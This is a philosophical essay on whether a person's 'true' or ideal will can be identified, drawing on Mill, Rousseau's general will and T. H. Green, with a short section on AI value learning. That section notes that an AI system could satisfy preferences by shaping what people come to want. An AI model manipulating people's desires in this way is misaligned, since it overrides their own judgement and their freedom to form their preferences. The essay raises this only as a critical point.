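# Identifying a person's true or ideal will, and whether AI value learning can rely on it

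## What it means to want something other than what one chooses

A person's ideal will is what they would want after some correction, such as more information, more time to think or better self-control. Philosophers have long held that it can differ from what the person actually chooses. In 1762, Jean-Jacques Rousseau based a theory of the state on a version of this idea, a general will directed at the common good. Some researchers now propose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should be guided by people's ideal will as well as by their instructions. The idea looks obvious in some cases and hopeless in others.

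### The bridge and the convent

John Stuart Mill gives an easy case in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

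The man wants to get across, and his only mistake is believing that the bridge will hold. If someone corrects that belief and changes nothing else about him, he stops. It makes no difference who tells him or in what words, and if he later doubts the officer, he can inspect the bridge. Many everyday corrections work this way. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants the liquid in a glass after learning that it is poison, not water.

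If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the officer should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A man who hears the warning and crosses anyway, perhaps because his daughter is ill on the other side, has made no factual mistake for the officer to correct.

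Suppose a novice in a convent must decide whether to take her vows or leave for the city. After five years in either place, she would not want to move to the other. In both cases she would be calm, well informed and sincere in saying that she has the life she wants. It is hard to see which of these two later selves represents the novice's true will.

The convent example is invented, but philosophers have discussed several similar cases. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, mentions the choice between a secular and a religious life, and asks how anyone could compare the loves and hates of the different people one might become. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he takes up.

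In these cases, unlike the bridge case, the choice changes the chooser. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates this with an ice cream example. Someone who picks licorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards, so those tastes can determine which flavour was the better pick. Someone who picks a way of life may cultivate some sensibilities and stifle others. The novice's tastes cannot determine whether she chose well in the same way, because they are part of what she is choosing.

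One might reply that she needs more facts, including facts about how her attitudes will change. Bykvist thinks this reply works for some people. If the novice wants convent life only on condition that she will go on wanting it, then learning how she will feel later bears on her decision. But ideals don't usually carry that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and stopped caring. Similarly, a novice who believes that God has called her to the convent can accept every prediction about how much she would enjoy the city and still want to stay, and she may see that enjoyment as a danger.

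The case also seems unlike ordinary temptation, where most people are comfortable treating one set of wishes as the real one. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who at one o'clock wants to spend five minutes on social media, who once logged on will want to stay for thirty, and who after logging off will again think that five would have been best. The wish for thirty minutes is short-lived and conflicts with the person's own earlier and later judgement, so it is natural to discount it as not belonging to the "true self". Pettigrew finds it much less attractive to discount preferences in this way when the change is lasting and profound, as when someone adopts a child and comes to value family life over the friendships and charity work that mattered before. Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have doesn't help much either, since those higher-order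 preferences often change along with the rest, so that the nun is glad she loves the convent and the city-dweller is glad she doesn't.

### Existence, evidence and authority

A person's *expressed will* is what they choose, say or vote for now, before any correction. Their *ideal will* is what they would want after a correction or improvement, whichever theory describes it. An *idealisation procedure* is the stated set of changes meant to lead from the first to the second. The procedure adds one fact for the man at the bridge and a little self-control for the social media user. For the novice, "let her gain experience" has at least two versions, which give opposite results.

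Three separate questions arise about any supposed ideal will:

- The *existence question* is whether there is a determinate fact about what the person's ideal will is.
- The *evidence question* is whether anyone, the person included, could find that fact out, and from what.
- The *authority question* is whether the ideal will, if someone found it, would justify acting against the expressed will.

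The answer to the existence question is plainly yes for the man at the bridge but doubtful for the novice. A grid of the kind Bykvist uses shows why her case is doubtful. Each row stands for a life she might lead, and the numbers in it show how strongly she would favour each of the two lives open to her if she were leading that one. The numbers are invented.

| Life she actually leads | Her attitude to convent life | Her attitude to city life |
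|---|---|---|
| Convent | 7 | 2 |
| City | 3 | 9 |

In each row, the higher number is for the life she is leading. Bykvist argues that we should judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, which would mean comparing the 7 with the 9. But this comparison needs a single scale for the nun's attitudes and the city-dweller's, and Bykvist's basic model does not assume that one exists.

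Even if a person's present and future values could be measured on a common scale, someone would still have to choose how to weight them. Pettigrew prefers to treat a person as a series of selves and take a weighted average of how much they value each outcome. Suppose the novice values the convent at 6 and the city at 3 today, and her future self will value them at 7 and 9. If the two selves get equal weight, the convent scores higher, by 6.5 to 6. If her present self gets only a quarter of the weight, the city scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.75. Someone who doubted that the novice had a determinate ideal will could also doubt that there are determinate weights.

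Bykvist shows that the trouble can arise even when the two later women agree. Suppose a different woman, if she lived in the convent, would feel neutral about convent life (0) and dislike the thought of the city (−2). If she lived in the city, she would like both lives but like the convent more (8 against 6). She prefers the convent whichever life she leads, so the convent seems better for her. Yet she would be neutral about her life in the convent and favour her life in the city, so it seems that the city is good for her and the convent is not. These two reasonable ways of inferring what is good for a person from her attitudes contradict each other. Bykvist responds by giving up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. Anyone defining a person's ideal will has to decide, at least, which of her attitudes the definition is about.

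Even if there were a fact about which life the novice would want on full reflection, she might have no way to learn it in time. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul compares big personal decisions to deciding whether to become a vampire. People naturally want to choose by imagining what each future would be like, but in these cases they lack that information beforehand. The novice can visit the city for a week, but that won't tell her what five years there would do to her, and she cannot live both lives and compare them.

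Researchers can have good evidence about how a person would feel later even if she has no ideal will. Suppose they have followed thousands of novices and can predict with near certainty how this one would feel after five years in either place. If she has no ideal will, even knowing everything about the two women she could become would not give her one.

Mill writes in *On Liberty* that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. This is part of his case for leaving people alone. It also helps explain an exception he makes, that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. A man who cannot leave no longer shows, by staying, that the position suits him. Likewise, the nun's staying would be very little evidence of her will if the abbess had locked the door.

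The authority question remains. At the bridge, the answer to all three questions is yes, which makes the case feel simple but can also mislead. In a second case, the answers differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a smoker who drives across town to reach the tobacconist before it closes, knowing that she will probably miss the train to an appointment she cares about very much. She longs to be rid of the craving. There is a fairly clear fact about what she would do with better self-control, and she could report it herself. But it does not follow that her passenger may grab the wheel, or that the state may close the shop for her sake. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that when people who think themselves more rational than others reason this way, they end up coercing those others in the name of their "real" selves.

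Certainty about the novice's future contentment also would not obviously entitle anyone to drag her to the city or keep her in the convent. Mill's rule for the risky bridge, which is to tell people what we know and leave the decision to them, seems to fit her better than his rule for the unsafe one. And people sometimes have good grounds to delay a choice without any theory of the chooser's ideal will. A convent could make every novice wait another year before taking vows because vows are hard to undo.

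### Making something good, and showing that it is good

People who appeal to the ideal will may mean that an informed desire *makes* its object good for the person, or that the desire is *evidence* that the object is good for some other reason. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls this the difference between "ground" and "track". He supposes that he has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. On the grounding view, pineapple is good for him because he would want it if he knew what it was like. On the tracking view, it is good for him for some independent reason, and his informed liking is a fairly reliable sign of that.

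Sobel defends a grounding view, which he traces partly to Mill. Mill proposed that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for itself, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. In the essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith discusses a broader, related view that an idealised version of you determines what you should value. He calls this "idealizing subjectivism" and doubts it can supply an authoritative standard, partly because of indeterminacy.

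The grounding and tracking views agree that the man at the bridge should stay out of the river, but they differ about the novice. On the grounding view, her ideal will makes a life good for her, so if she has two equally qualified ideal wills, there may be no fact about which life is better for her. On the tracking view, an ideal will is only evidence of what is good for her. If the two wills conflict, at least one may be wrong, and there may still be a truth about her vocation that both the nun and the city-dweller could miss. A bishop who holds the tracking view can therefore tell the novice that even her fully informed self would be mistaken. He can't say this on the grounding view, because what her fully informed self wants determines what is good for her.

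The grounding view faces a challenge that Sobel takes from the philosopher David Enoch. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and cleaning the watch would be pointless. Enoch argues that, in the same way, if desires make things good, there is no reason to insist on improving them first. Improving them seems to presuppose an independent truth for the improved desires to match, which is the tracking view.

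Sobel answers that the improvement can aim at an independent truth about what the options are like, which does not yet settle which option is good. For example, to find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester cleans the palate between samples and varies their order, but needs no prior opinion about which flavour should win. Without accurate information, Sobel says, a person desires the option as she falsely imagines it, and this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they didn't "really" want something.

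That seems a good account of the man at the bridge, who wanted to cross a sound bridge and was about to step onto an unsound one. It also explains why ignorance can matter even if nothing is good independently of desire. It explains the novice's case less well. Sobel accepts that the argument loses its force to the extent that a procedure cannot deliver an accurate forecast, and an accurate forecast of the novice's life in the city includes her becoming someone who likes it. She can know this and still not know whether that liking should count.

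### Value learning

In AI research, *value learning* means methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, instead of having a system pursue a goal its programmers fixed in advance. Designers look past expressed preferences partly because people's current wishes may be confused, biased or ignorant. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives this as the case for coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can also satisfy expressed preferences by shaping what people come to want, much as the novice would end up satisfied in either the convent or the city.

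## Rousseau's general will and how citizens are supposed to find it

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau asks how people can live under common laws while each still obeys only himself. His answer (Book I, chapter 6) is that everyone submits to the *general will*, the will directed at the common good of the community. Each citizen has this will alongside a private will concerned with his own affairs, such as his farm or trade. So when he obeys a law that expresses the general will, he is obeying himself, even if he would rather not follow the law.

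In *The Social Contract* II.3, Rousseau contrasts the general will with the *will of all*, which is only the sum of citizens' private wills. He says the general will is always right, but the people can be deceived about what it requires. So a citizen has a kind of ideal will, which he may act against when he votes or dodges a tax. Unlike the man at the bridge, who needed one fact, he can't discover this will alone, because the procedure for finding it requires an assembly.

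In I.7, Rousseau imagines someone who wants the rights of a citizen without the duties, and who thinks that paying his share would hurt him more than withholding it would hurt anyone else. The community will compel this man to obey, which means, in one of the book's best-known phrases, "that he will be forced to be free".

Rousseau's reason makes this less paradoxical than it sounds: giving each citizen to his country protects him from depending on any other person. If nobody enforced the laws, the weak would live at the mercy of the strong, and a man who pays his taxes under threat at least has no private master. The citizen has also agreed to the arrangement. Rousseau says in IV.2 that the social contract itself needs unanimous consent, though living in a free state counts as giving it.

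But Rousseau also claims that the law expresses what the tax dodger himself wills. Even a man who sells his vote, he writes in IV.1, has not extinguished the general will in himself, and apart from his bribe he wants the common good as much as anyone does. That's plausible for the tax dodger, who wants roads and courts and would be annoyed if others stopped paying for them. It is much less plausible for a citizen who thinks a law is bad for everybody. Isaiah Berlin's worry about coercion in the name of a "real" self applies most clearly to this citizen, and Rousseau's limits on the state give him little protection. The state may not impose burdens that are useless to the community, but the community alone judges what is useful (II.4).

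### Cancelling out private interests

In *The Social Contract* II.3, Rousseau says that if we take away from private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains as the sum of the differences. He gives no worked example, and interpreters disagree about what he meant. A simple way to make sense of the passage is to split each citizen's attitude to a law into two parts, one reflecting the interest he shares with everyone and one reflecting his private interest.

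Suppose Anne, Bernard and Claire are the only citizens of a village, and they are voting on whether to drain a marsh that breeds fever. Less fever is worth 2 to each of them (all the numbers here are invented). In one version, the mixed village, Anne owns land that would become dry enough to farm (+3), Bernard cuts reeds in the marsh for a living (−4), and Claire sells spades (+1). In the other, the fishing village, Anne and Bernard both fish in the marsh (−5 and −4), and Claire has no private stake.

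| | Anne | Bernard | Claire | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in both villages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Private interests in the mixed village | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall attitudes in the mixed village | 5 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| Private interests in the fishing village | −5 | −4 | 0 | −9 |
| Overall attitudes in the fishing village | −3 | −2 | 2 | −3 |

In the mixed village, the private interests add up to zero, so the overall attitudes add up to 6, the same as the shared interest, and draining wins by two votes to one. In the fishing village, the shared interest is just as strong, but the overall attitudes add up to −3 and draining loses by two votes to one.

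The argument therefore assumes that some people's private gains from a law equal other people's private losses, but nothing guarantees this. A larger assembly makes chance imbalances small compared with the total if people's interests are unrelated, but not if many voters share an interest, as a hundred people who fish in the same marsh would. Rousseau saw this danger and wrote that once factions form, there are only as many votes as there are associations.

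Balanced private interests aren't enough either if the assembly decides by majority vote. Suppose the private interests were −3, −3 and +6. They cancel, but adding the shared interest of 2 to each gives overall attitudes of −1, −1 and 8, so draining loses by two votes to one. Rousseau speaks of adding up "small differences", and if every private interest were smaller than 2, everyone would vote for draining, whether or not the private interests cancelled.

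An outsider who knew everyone's overall attitude still couldn't tell whether the private interests had cancelled out. The fishing village's overall attitudes of −3, −2 and 2 could also come from a village where draining would spoil the wells, making everyone worse off by 1, and where the private interests were −2, −1 and 3. In that village the private interests cancel out, and voting against draining would be the right decision.

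Canon (2022), in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, suggests a different kind of cancelling, in which selfish proposals defeat one another. In his example, a community decides how to pay for a turnpike. Suppose the road costs 9 and is worth 5 to each of three citizens. If they split the cost equally, each gains 2. Anne proposes to pay nothing, but Bernard and Claire would then pay 4.5 each and gain only 0.5, so they vote her proposal down. Bernard's and Claire's own proposals to pay nothing fail in the same way, which leaves equal sharing.

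This works only if nobody forms a coalition, as Canon stipulates. If Anne and Bernard agree to charge Claire the whole 9, each of them gains 5, Claire loses 4, and the proposal passes. The total gain is still 6, as it was with equal shares, so adding up attitudes can't distinguish the fair tax from the unfair one. Canon doesn't think citizens could use the calculation in real politics. On his reading, the calculation describes what the general will is, and citizens have to find that will by deliberating and voting.

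### When a vote reveals the general will

Rousseau never gives a single list of the conditions a vote has to meet, but he mentions several in different chapters:

- Citizens have adequate information (II.3).
- There are no factions, and each citizen thinks for himself. If factions exist anyway, there should be many of them and they should be equal (II.3).
- The law concerns everyone and applies to everyone. It may create classes or privileges, but it may not name the people who get them (II.4 and II.6).
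- The assembly counts every vote, though the vote need not be unanimous (a note to II.2).
- Citizens answer the right question, which is whether the law is good for the state and not whether it is good for them or their party (IV.1 and IV.2).

If Anne and Bernard met the last condition and answered the right question, they would set aside their private stake in the fishing. Draining would then win by three votes to none, with no selfish votes to cancel. The remaining danger would be honest mistakes, which is why some philosophers have tried to support Rousseau with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about how often majorities are right. So Rousseau seems to have two theories of voting. In II.3, counting the votes removes private interests from the result, while in IV.2 citizens have to set those interests aside before they vote.

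Canon reconciles the two by distinguishing preferences from judgements. A citizen expresses a preference when he votes for whatever benefits him, and makes a judgement when he asks whether a law is good for everyone. To make that judgement he still has to consider his own interests, because a law that harms him isn't good for everyone. On this view, Bernard should tell the assembly about his fishing, since it bears on whether draining the marsh without compensating him would be in the common interest.

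Rousseau says in *The Social Contract* II.3 that the general will would always emerge if informed citizens "had no communication one with another", and some readers take him to want a silent assembly. Canon thinks Rousseau meant to stop people trading votes. Canon points out that the later *Letters Written from the Mountain* describes deliberation as weighing the pros and cons, with a round in which people give reasons before they vote.

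In *Pluralism and the General Will*, Oprea (2019) finds two incompatible remedies for faction in Rousseau. A state can follow Sparta and use public education to make its citizens alike, or follow Rome and leave them different but sort them into many overlapping voting divisions, so that no interest group dominates. The Spartan remedy would make the general will easier to find because fewer private wills would conflict with it.

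An outside inspector could check some of Rousseau's conditions for a vote by reading the bill to see whether it named anyone, recounting the votes, and looking for organised parties. But a ballot doesn't show whether the voter was judging the common good or her own interest. Anne's vote against draining looks the same whether she was thinking about her fish or believed that draining would spoil the wells. And to judge whether the citizens had adequate information, the inspector would have to know which facts matter to the common good, which the vote was supposed to help settle.

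Rousseau does offer some outward signs of the general will. In IV.2 he says near-unanimity shows it is in control, while long, stormy debates show private interests gaining ground. But he adds that unanimity also returns when citizens have lost their freedom and vote out of fear or flattery, so a unanimous vote can come from a very healthy state or a very sick one. His example is the Roman senators who cursed Vitellius, a rival for the throne, while making enough noise that he could never find out what each had said.

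### The citizen who loses the vote

In *The Social Contract* IV.2, Rousseau asks how a citizen can be free when he has to obey a law he voted against. He answers that citizens vote on whether the law agrees with the general will, not on whether they approve of the law, and the count of the votes settles the question. In Rousseau's view, losing the vote proves that the citizen was mistaken about the general will. If his opinion had won, he would have achieved the opposite of what he willed, and so would not have been free.

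Claire would have reason to object. In the fishing village she votes for draining, loses, and is supposed to conclude that she was mistaken, when she was right and her neighbours were protecting their catch. Rousseau replies that his argument presupposes a majority that still has the qualities of the general will, and that without one nobody is free, whichever side they take. So Claire can't learn from the count alone that she was wrong. She also needs to know that her neighbours voted honestly, which, as we saw, is very hard to check.

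On a procedural reading, the general will is the outcome of a properly conducted vote. Gopal Sreenivasan, quoted in *Desire, Decision and Faculty*, calls it "the constrained deliberative decision of the community". This explains why losing the vote proves that I was mistaken, since there was nothing but the outcome to be right about. But Rousseau then claims that if my opinion had won, I would have got the opposite of what I willed. That is very odd on this reading because, in a point Canon credits to Christopher Bertram, winning would have shown my opinion to be the general will.

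Hatch (2024) raises two further objections in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*. First, Rousseau says in IV.1 that the general will remains "constant, unalterable and pure" even when private interests capture the assembly, but a procedure that people abuse has surely been corrupted. Second, the conditions on the vote don't guarantee that it will aim at the common good, and Hatch says Sreenivasan admits this.

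Other readers define the general will by the common good, independently of any vote. Joshua Cohen argues that citizens have a general will when they share an understanding of their common good, know that they share it, and give it priority over their private interests. This explains how the general will can survive a corrupt assembly and why winning a vote could frustrate my own will. If I want the common good but am wrong about what serves it, I am better off losing. But on this reading, losing doesn't prove that I was wrong, because the majority could be wrong instead.

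Hatch mainly objects that these accounts give voting too small a role. Rousseau says in III.15 that the English are free only while they are electing their parliament, however well the parliament might govern afterwards. Hatch uses the analogy of a couple who share a view of what is good for them both. If one replaces the television without telling the other, they have not decided to replace it together, even if both would have judged it a good idea.

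In a 2012 article on Rousseau's legacy, Bertram distinguishes a democratic conception of the general will, on which it is what the people decide, from a transcendent conception, on which there is a fact about what they ought to decide. According to Hatch, Bertram thinks the two are compatible because everyone wants to act in common, to be fair, and to promote the common good, and voting serves all three aims, partly because it is a reliable way to discover what the common good requires. In the fishing village example, however, voting is not a reliable way to discover this.

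Hatch proposes that the general will is a shared capacity to decide, guided by a publicly shared conception of the common good. The judges of a supreme court share the power to decide cases in this sense, since none of them can use it alone. Before the vote, citizens want whatever law is best for all of them, but they have not yet decided on a particular law. Similarly, suppose someone resolves to adopt the best diet, which is in fact the Mediterranean one. In a sense he already wants the Mediterranean diet, but he hasn't yet decided to eat more olive oil.

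This gives the most natural account of the citizen who is outvoted. He willed that the citizens decide together, so he would not have got what he willed if his opinion had overridden the vote. But this requires an unusual citizen, whose will about the law stays undecided until the votes are counted. Hatch accepts this and quotes *Emile*, Rousseau's book on education, which says that good institutions "denature" people so that each feels himself part of a whole. A citizen who simply wants his own view to win has only what Hatch calls "shareholder's freedom", a small stake in decisions that may go against him, and what he wants can still differ from what the law demands.

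Canon thinks some of the disagreement arises because Rousseau used one phrase for three things: a community's implicit will, a declared will that an assembly expresses by voting, and each citizen's personal will toward the common good. In the *Discourse on Political Economy* of 1755, Rousseau spoke only of the implicit will and said that rulers need only be just to be sure of following it. By 1762 he based legitimate law on citizens' personal general wills, declared by a vote. Canon adds that votes also teach citizens about their common good, and that Rousseau treats competent majorities as infallible. But if a majority counts as competent only when it has seen the common good correctly, its infallibility gives the losing side very little reason to think it was wrong.

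All these accounts give judgement a large role. Scott argues instead that the general will rests mainly on the passions that lead people to identify with their community, though he agrees that reason helps them see their common interest.

The accounts lead to different answers to the existence, evidence and authority questions:

| Reading | Is there a general will before the vote? | What is the evidence for it? | Why should the loser obey? |
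|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a procedure (Sreenivasan) | No | The count, if the vote met the conditions | He accepted the procedure |
| Common good (Cohen) | Yes | Anything that bears on the common good, including the vote | The law serves a good he puts first |
| Democratic and transcendent together (Bertram) | Yes, as a fact about what to choose | The vote, so far as it is reliable | He wants to act jointly, fairly and for the common good |
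| Shared capacity (Hatch) | Only as a shared aim, without a particular law | The count, which completes the decision | He took part, and wanted a joint decision |
| Personal wills declared by vote (Canon) | Yes, in each citizen | The count, if the voters are competent | The law comes from a will he already has |

### The lawgiver

If the common good exists before the vote, someone outside the assembly might see it before the citizens do. Rousseau thinks a new state needs such a person. In II.6 he asks how "a blind multitude, which often does not know what it wills", could write its own system of laws. He says the people want what is good for them but don't always see it.

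Rousseau's solution in II.7 is the lawgiver, an exceptional founder who drafts the first laws. Ideally this would be an intelligence that understood all human passions and felt none of them, and he says it would take gods to give men laws. People learn to value good laws by living under them, so to choose such laws at the start, they would already need the public spirit that the laws are meant to produce. They wouldn't understand the lawgiver's reasons, and he has no right to use force, so he tells them that the laws come from the gods.

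Rousseau gives the lawgiver no power to enact laws. Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's laws, gave up his throne before drafting them. The decemvirs who drafted laws for Rome told the people that nothing could pass without their consent. Rousseau says that only a free vote can give assurance that one person's will agrees with the general will. He is therefore stricter about authority than "forced to be free" suggests, since even someone who sees the general will perfectly may only propose laws.

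But if a people needs a lawgiver, then a vote can't be relied on to reveal the general will of people as they are, even if they are well informed and free of factions. They must first become citizens of the right kind, and Rousseau says the lawgiver must feel capable of "changing human nature" to make them so. The laws will then have shaped the people who later approve of them. Their approval is sincere, but a different lawgiver might have produced a people equally attached to different laws, just as the novice's contentment was sincere in either the convent or the city.

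Rousseau gives a reason to distrust this kind of approval. In I.2 he says that slaves lose even the desire to escape and come to love their servitude. If that love isn't evidence that slavery suits them, a people's love of its institutions can't by itself show that the lawgiver understood its will.

Canon argues that Rousseau noticed a version of this problem while revising the book. In an early draft, the Geneva Manuscript, the people knew the general will only through the lawgiver's laws, so they had no independent way to judge those laws. For the published version, he cut several passages in which people could know the general will without deliberating, softened his account of how the lawgiver changes human nature, and added the decemvirs' promise. These changes protect the people's right to refuse a law more than they protect the independence of the judgement people would use in refusing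 it.

Citizens also need to recognise a genuine lawgiver. Rousseau says that anyone can buy an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear, and that the real proof is the lawgiver's "great soul", which shows in laws that last. His examples are Jewish law and the law of Islam, which had endured for many centuries. But citizens have to vote on a new lawgiver's proposals before they can see whether the laws will last.

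## T. H. Green: the true self as a person's full development

Rousseau treated laws that last for centuries as the proof of a genuine lawgiver. Thomas Hill Green (1836–82), an Oxford philosopher, began instead with the individual. He thought that people seek lasting satisfaction and find it only by developing their capacities in a way that includes the good of others. He founded British idealism, a school which held that reality depends on thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, he also sat on Oxford's town council and campaigned for compulsory schooling, the regulation of labour, and temperance.

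### From desire to the common good

Green's main account is in *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883). He imagines a man who at the same time wants revenge for an insult, has some bodily want, feels a duty to do something else, and fears the consequences of acting. While the man is undecided, these impulses are only influences on him. He wills something when he identifies himself with one of them and takes its object "as for the time his good".

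Green's other example is Esau, who in the Book of Genesis sells his birthright for a meal. Hunger alone doesn't explain this, because Esau also had to think of himself as finding his good in the meal. Green says this is why Esau holds himself responsible for the sale. Esau's expressed will is therefore really his own, even though its object is poor, and Green doesn't need to attribute the sale to a lower self separate from the true Esau.

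The Stanford entry questions whether anyone who acts on an idea of the good must be acting on an idea of his *own* good. A woman who sends money to strangers after an earthquake may think only of them. The entry suggests Green could reply that adopting an end makes it part of one's good. When someone becomes a parent, for example, how well the children do partly determines how well the parent's own life goes.

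Esau will be hungry again the next day. Green thinks people are aware of themselves as outlasting any particular desire, and so they form the idea of something that would satisfy them fully and permanently. A large sum of pleasures can't be that thing, because pleasures come one at a time and each new one brings a person no nearer to it. In "On the Different Senses of 'Freedom'", an essay published after his death, Green adds that people always seek self-satisfaction but ordinarily seek it in objects that cannot provide it. Dimova-Cookson, in *Where does real freedom begin?*, reads this as a description of learning, in which people get what they wanted, find that it doesn't satisfy them, and turn to something better.

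Green next claims that a person can be satisfied in this way only by developing his capacities. Brink (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Perfect Freedom*. A responsible person can step back from his desires, ask what it would be best to do, and act on the answer. These abilities make him the kind of self he is, so a good that satisfies the self must involve exercising them. If this is right, he has a reason to care about his development whatever he wants. But it doesn't obviously follow that nothing else would satisfy him. A man might think hard about how to live, decide to spend his days fishing, and remain content until he dies.

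Green has two arguments for including the good of others. One is that people already care about others for their own sake, so a man can't picture himself in a better state without picturing others "as sharing it with him". The other is that a person seeking a permanent good wants one that will survive him, such as the welfare of his family. Green describes moral progress as the gradual widening of this concern to all human beings. He thinks the Greeks had the idea of free people looking after one another but applied it only to small groups surrounded by slaves.

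These arguments work well for families but much less well for strangers. A man who founds a dynasty by ruining his neighbours has a lasting interest in the good of other people, his descendants. To rule him out, Green has to add that a true good is one everyone can share, and this requirement doesn't follow from the wish for permanence.

Another difficulty is that any one person can develop only so far. Green says that each of us has to fulfil the duties of a particular station, which limits us even as it makes us useful. If the novice takes her vows, she may become a fine teacher of children and never find out that she could have run a business. Green did not think anyone had ever fully realised their capabilities, or could in life as we know it. He located their full realisation in an eternal mind. This lets him say that there is a fact about each person's ideal will even if nobody ever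 attains it, but the eternal mind is a large assumption. Tyler (1996), in *Thomas Hill Green and the Philosophical Foundations of Politics*, argues that Green's system can do without the specifically religious side of this idea. But without a mind in which the capabilities are already complete, it is less clear why there must be a single way of completing them.

### Three kinds of freedom

Brink finds three kinds of freedom in Green's writings. An invented bricklayer, who spends most evenings and half his wages in a pub, can illustrate them:

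- *Juristic freedom* is the absence of compulsion or restraint by other people. The bricklayer has it if nobody drags him into the pub or bars the door.
- *Moral freedom* is the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. He has it if he can ask himself whether to go home and can act on the answer, even if he usually doesn't. If his craving is irresistible, he lacks it.
- *Real freedom* is the good use of that capacity, in pursuit of his own development and the common good. He gains it as he comes to live in that way.

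Green distinguished moral from real freedom to solve a problem in Kant, who had identified a free will with one that follows practical reason. If that were the only kind of freedom, nobody who did wrong would be acting freely, and we couldn't hold wrongdoers responsible. Green answered that responsibility requires only moral freedom, the capacity to follow reason. The bricklayer is therefore responsible for his drinking if he has this capacity, even though he falls short of real freedom.

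Brink argues that all three belong to a single idea of self-determination. Another person's threats can stop the bricklayer from governing himself, and so can his own cravings. Because real freedom includes juristic freedom, Brink thinks Green can admit that restrictive laws take away some of people's liberty. Brink presents this as a reply to Isaiah Berlin, who counted Green among the defenders of positive liberty.

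In a lecture published in 1881, Green called freedom "a positive power or capacity of doing or enjoying something worth doing or enjoying", and one that we enjoy in common with others. Dimova-Cookson (2012), in *Liberty as welfare*, argues that he used "positive freedom" to mean both the *ability* to develop oneself and contribute to the common good, and the *true willing* of someone who is actually doing so.

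If the town teaches the bricklayer's daughter to read, she has that ability whether or not she ever opens a book. Dimova-Cookson points out that an ability to do good is also an ability not to do it, so this kind of freedom leaves the choice to her. A person has the freedom of true willing only after choosing well. The town can provide a school without knowing what the girl's ideal will is, but it can't will the good for her, and Green says that people who act under compulsion are not free.

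### How to recognise a true object of will

Green offers two kinds of evidence about which objects are worth willing. The first is lasting satisfaction, which Swinbank (2019), in *Freedom as the pursuit of self-realisation*, contrasts with Kant's test of whether a principle could hold for everyone. For Green, an action serves a person's good if it contributes to a lasting satisfaction that comes from bettering himself.

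"Satisfaction" here could mean a feeling or the actual fulfilment of one's capacities. If it is a feeling, we can ask people about it, but the novice would report it in either life. If it is fulfilment, her report isn't enough, and we also need to know which capacities she has and which matter most.

Discontent is no easier to interpret. Green says that someone whose capacities lie unused feels thwarted. The bricklayer could feel this way on a Sunday morning, but so could a nurse in a poor district who works for others all her life and never feels that she has done enough. Green admired this kind of self-denial, so he could hardly conclude that she had chosen the wrong object.

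Green's other evidence is the record of moral progress in institutions. He thinks that people have built up institutions, customs and shared moral judgements because they had an idea of a better state of themselves, and that an individual's conviction about what is truly good reflects what these have achieved so far. The bricklayer can consult these customs as well as his own mood, because they preserve some of what generations of people learned from being drunkards and good fathers. Bernard Bosanquet later developed this side of Green's view.

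But customs also preserve mistakes. Slavery lasted for centuries, and Green didn't regard it as a discovery about the human good. He counts only the institutions that contribute to "the perfection of life", and we already need some idea of what perfection is to pick those out. He also thinks that history couldn't refute the general belief in progress. He admits that much of what we observe appears inconsistent with it, but says that its authority doesn't rest on observation. Tyler concludes that the belief is unwarranted. Someone who gave it up could still learn from particular institutions, but would have to explain why each one was evidence of anything beyond its own survival.

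### Restricting the drink trade

In his 1881 lecture *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, Green defends laws that limit what people may buy, sell or agree to. He says that past Acts of Parliament restricting employers, parents and house-builders had greatly increased the real freedom of society. He also supported restrictions on the sale of alcohol. He says the state can't directly make people good, but it should "maintain the conditions without which a free exercise of the human faculties is impossible".

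Suppose the bricklayer's town closes its pubs. Much of the case for this doesn't depend on a theory of his ideal will. If his children are going hungry, the town can act for their sake. It can also claim that the family will be able to do more, and check this by finding out how much of his wages he now brings home, whether the children go to school, and whether he has started drinking in someone's cellar instead. If people just move their drinking to cellars and the children are as hungry as before, the law has failed by its own standard.

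The claim that the bricklayer himself really wanted a sober life is much harder to check. Five years later he may say that he is glad of the law. That is some evidence, especially if he tries drink again on a visit to the next town and doesn't much enjoy it. But he may just have got used to the law, as Rousseau's slaves got used to servitude. If he still resents it, a supporter of the law can reply that he hasn't yet developed far enough to appreciate it. A supporter who counts his gladness as confirmation but explains away his resentment isn't testing the claim, because neither response could count against it.

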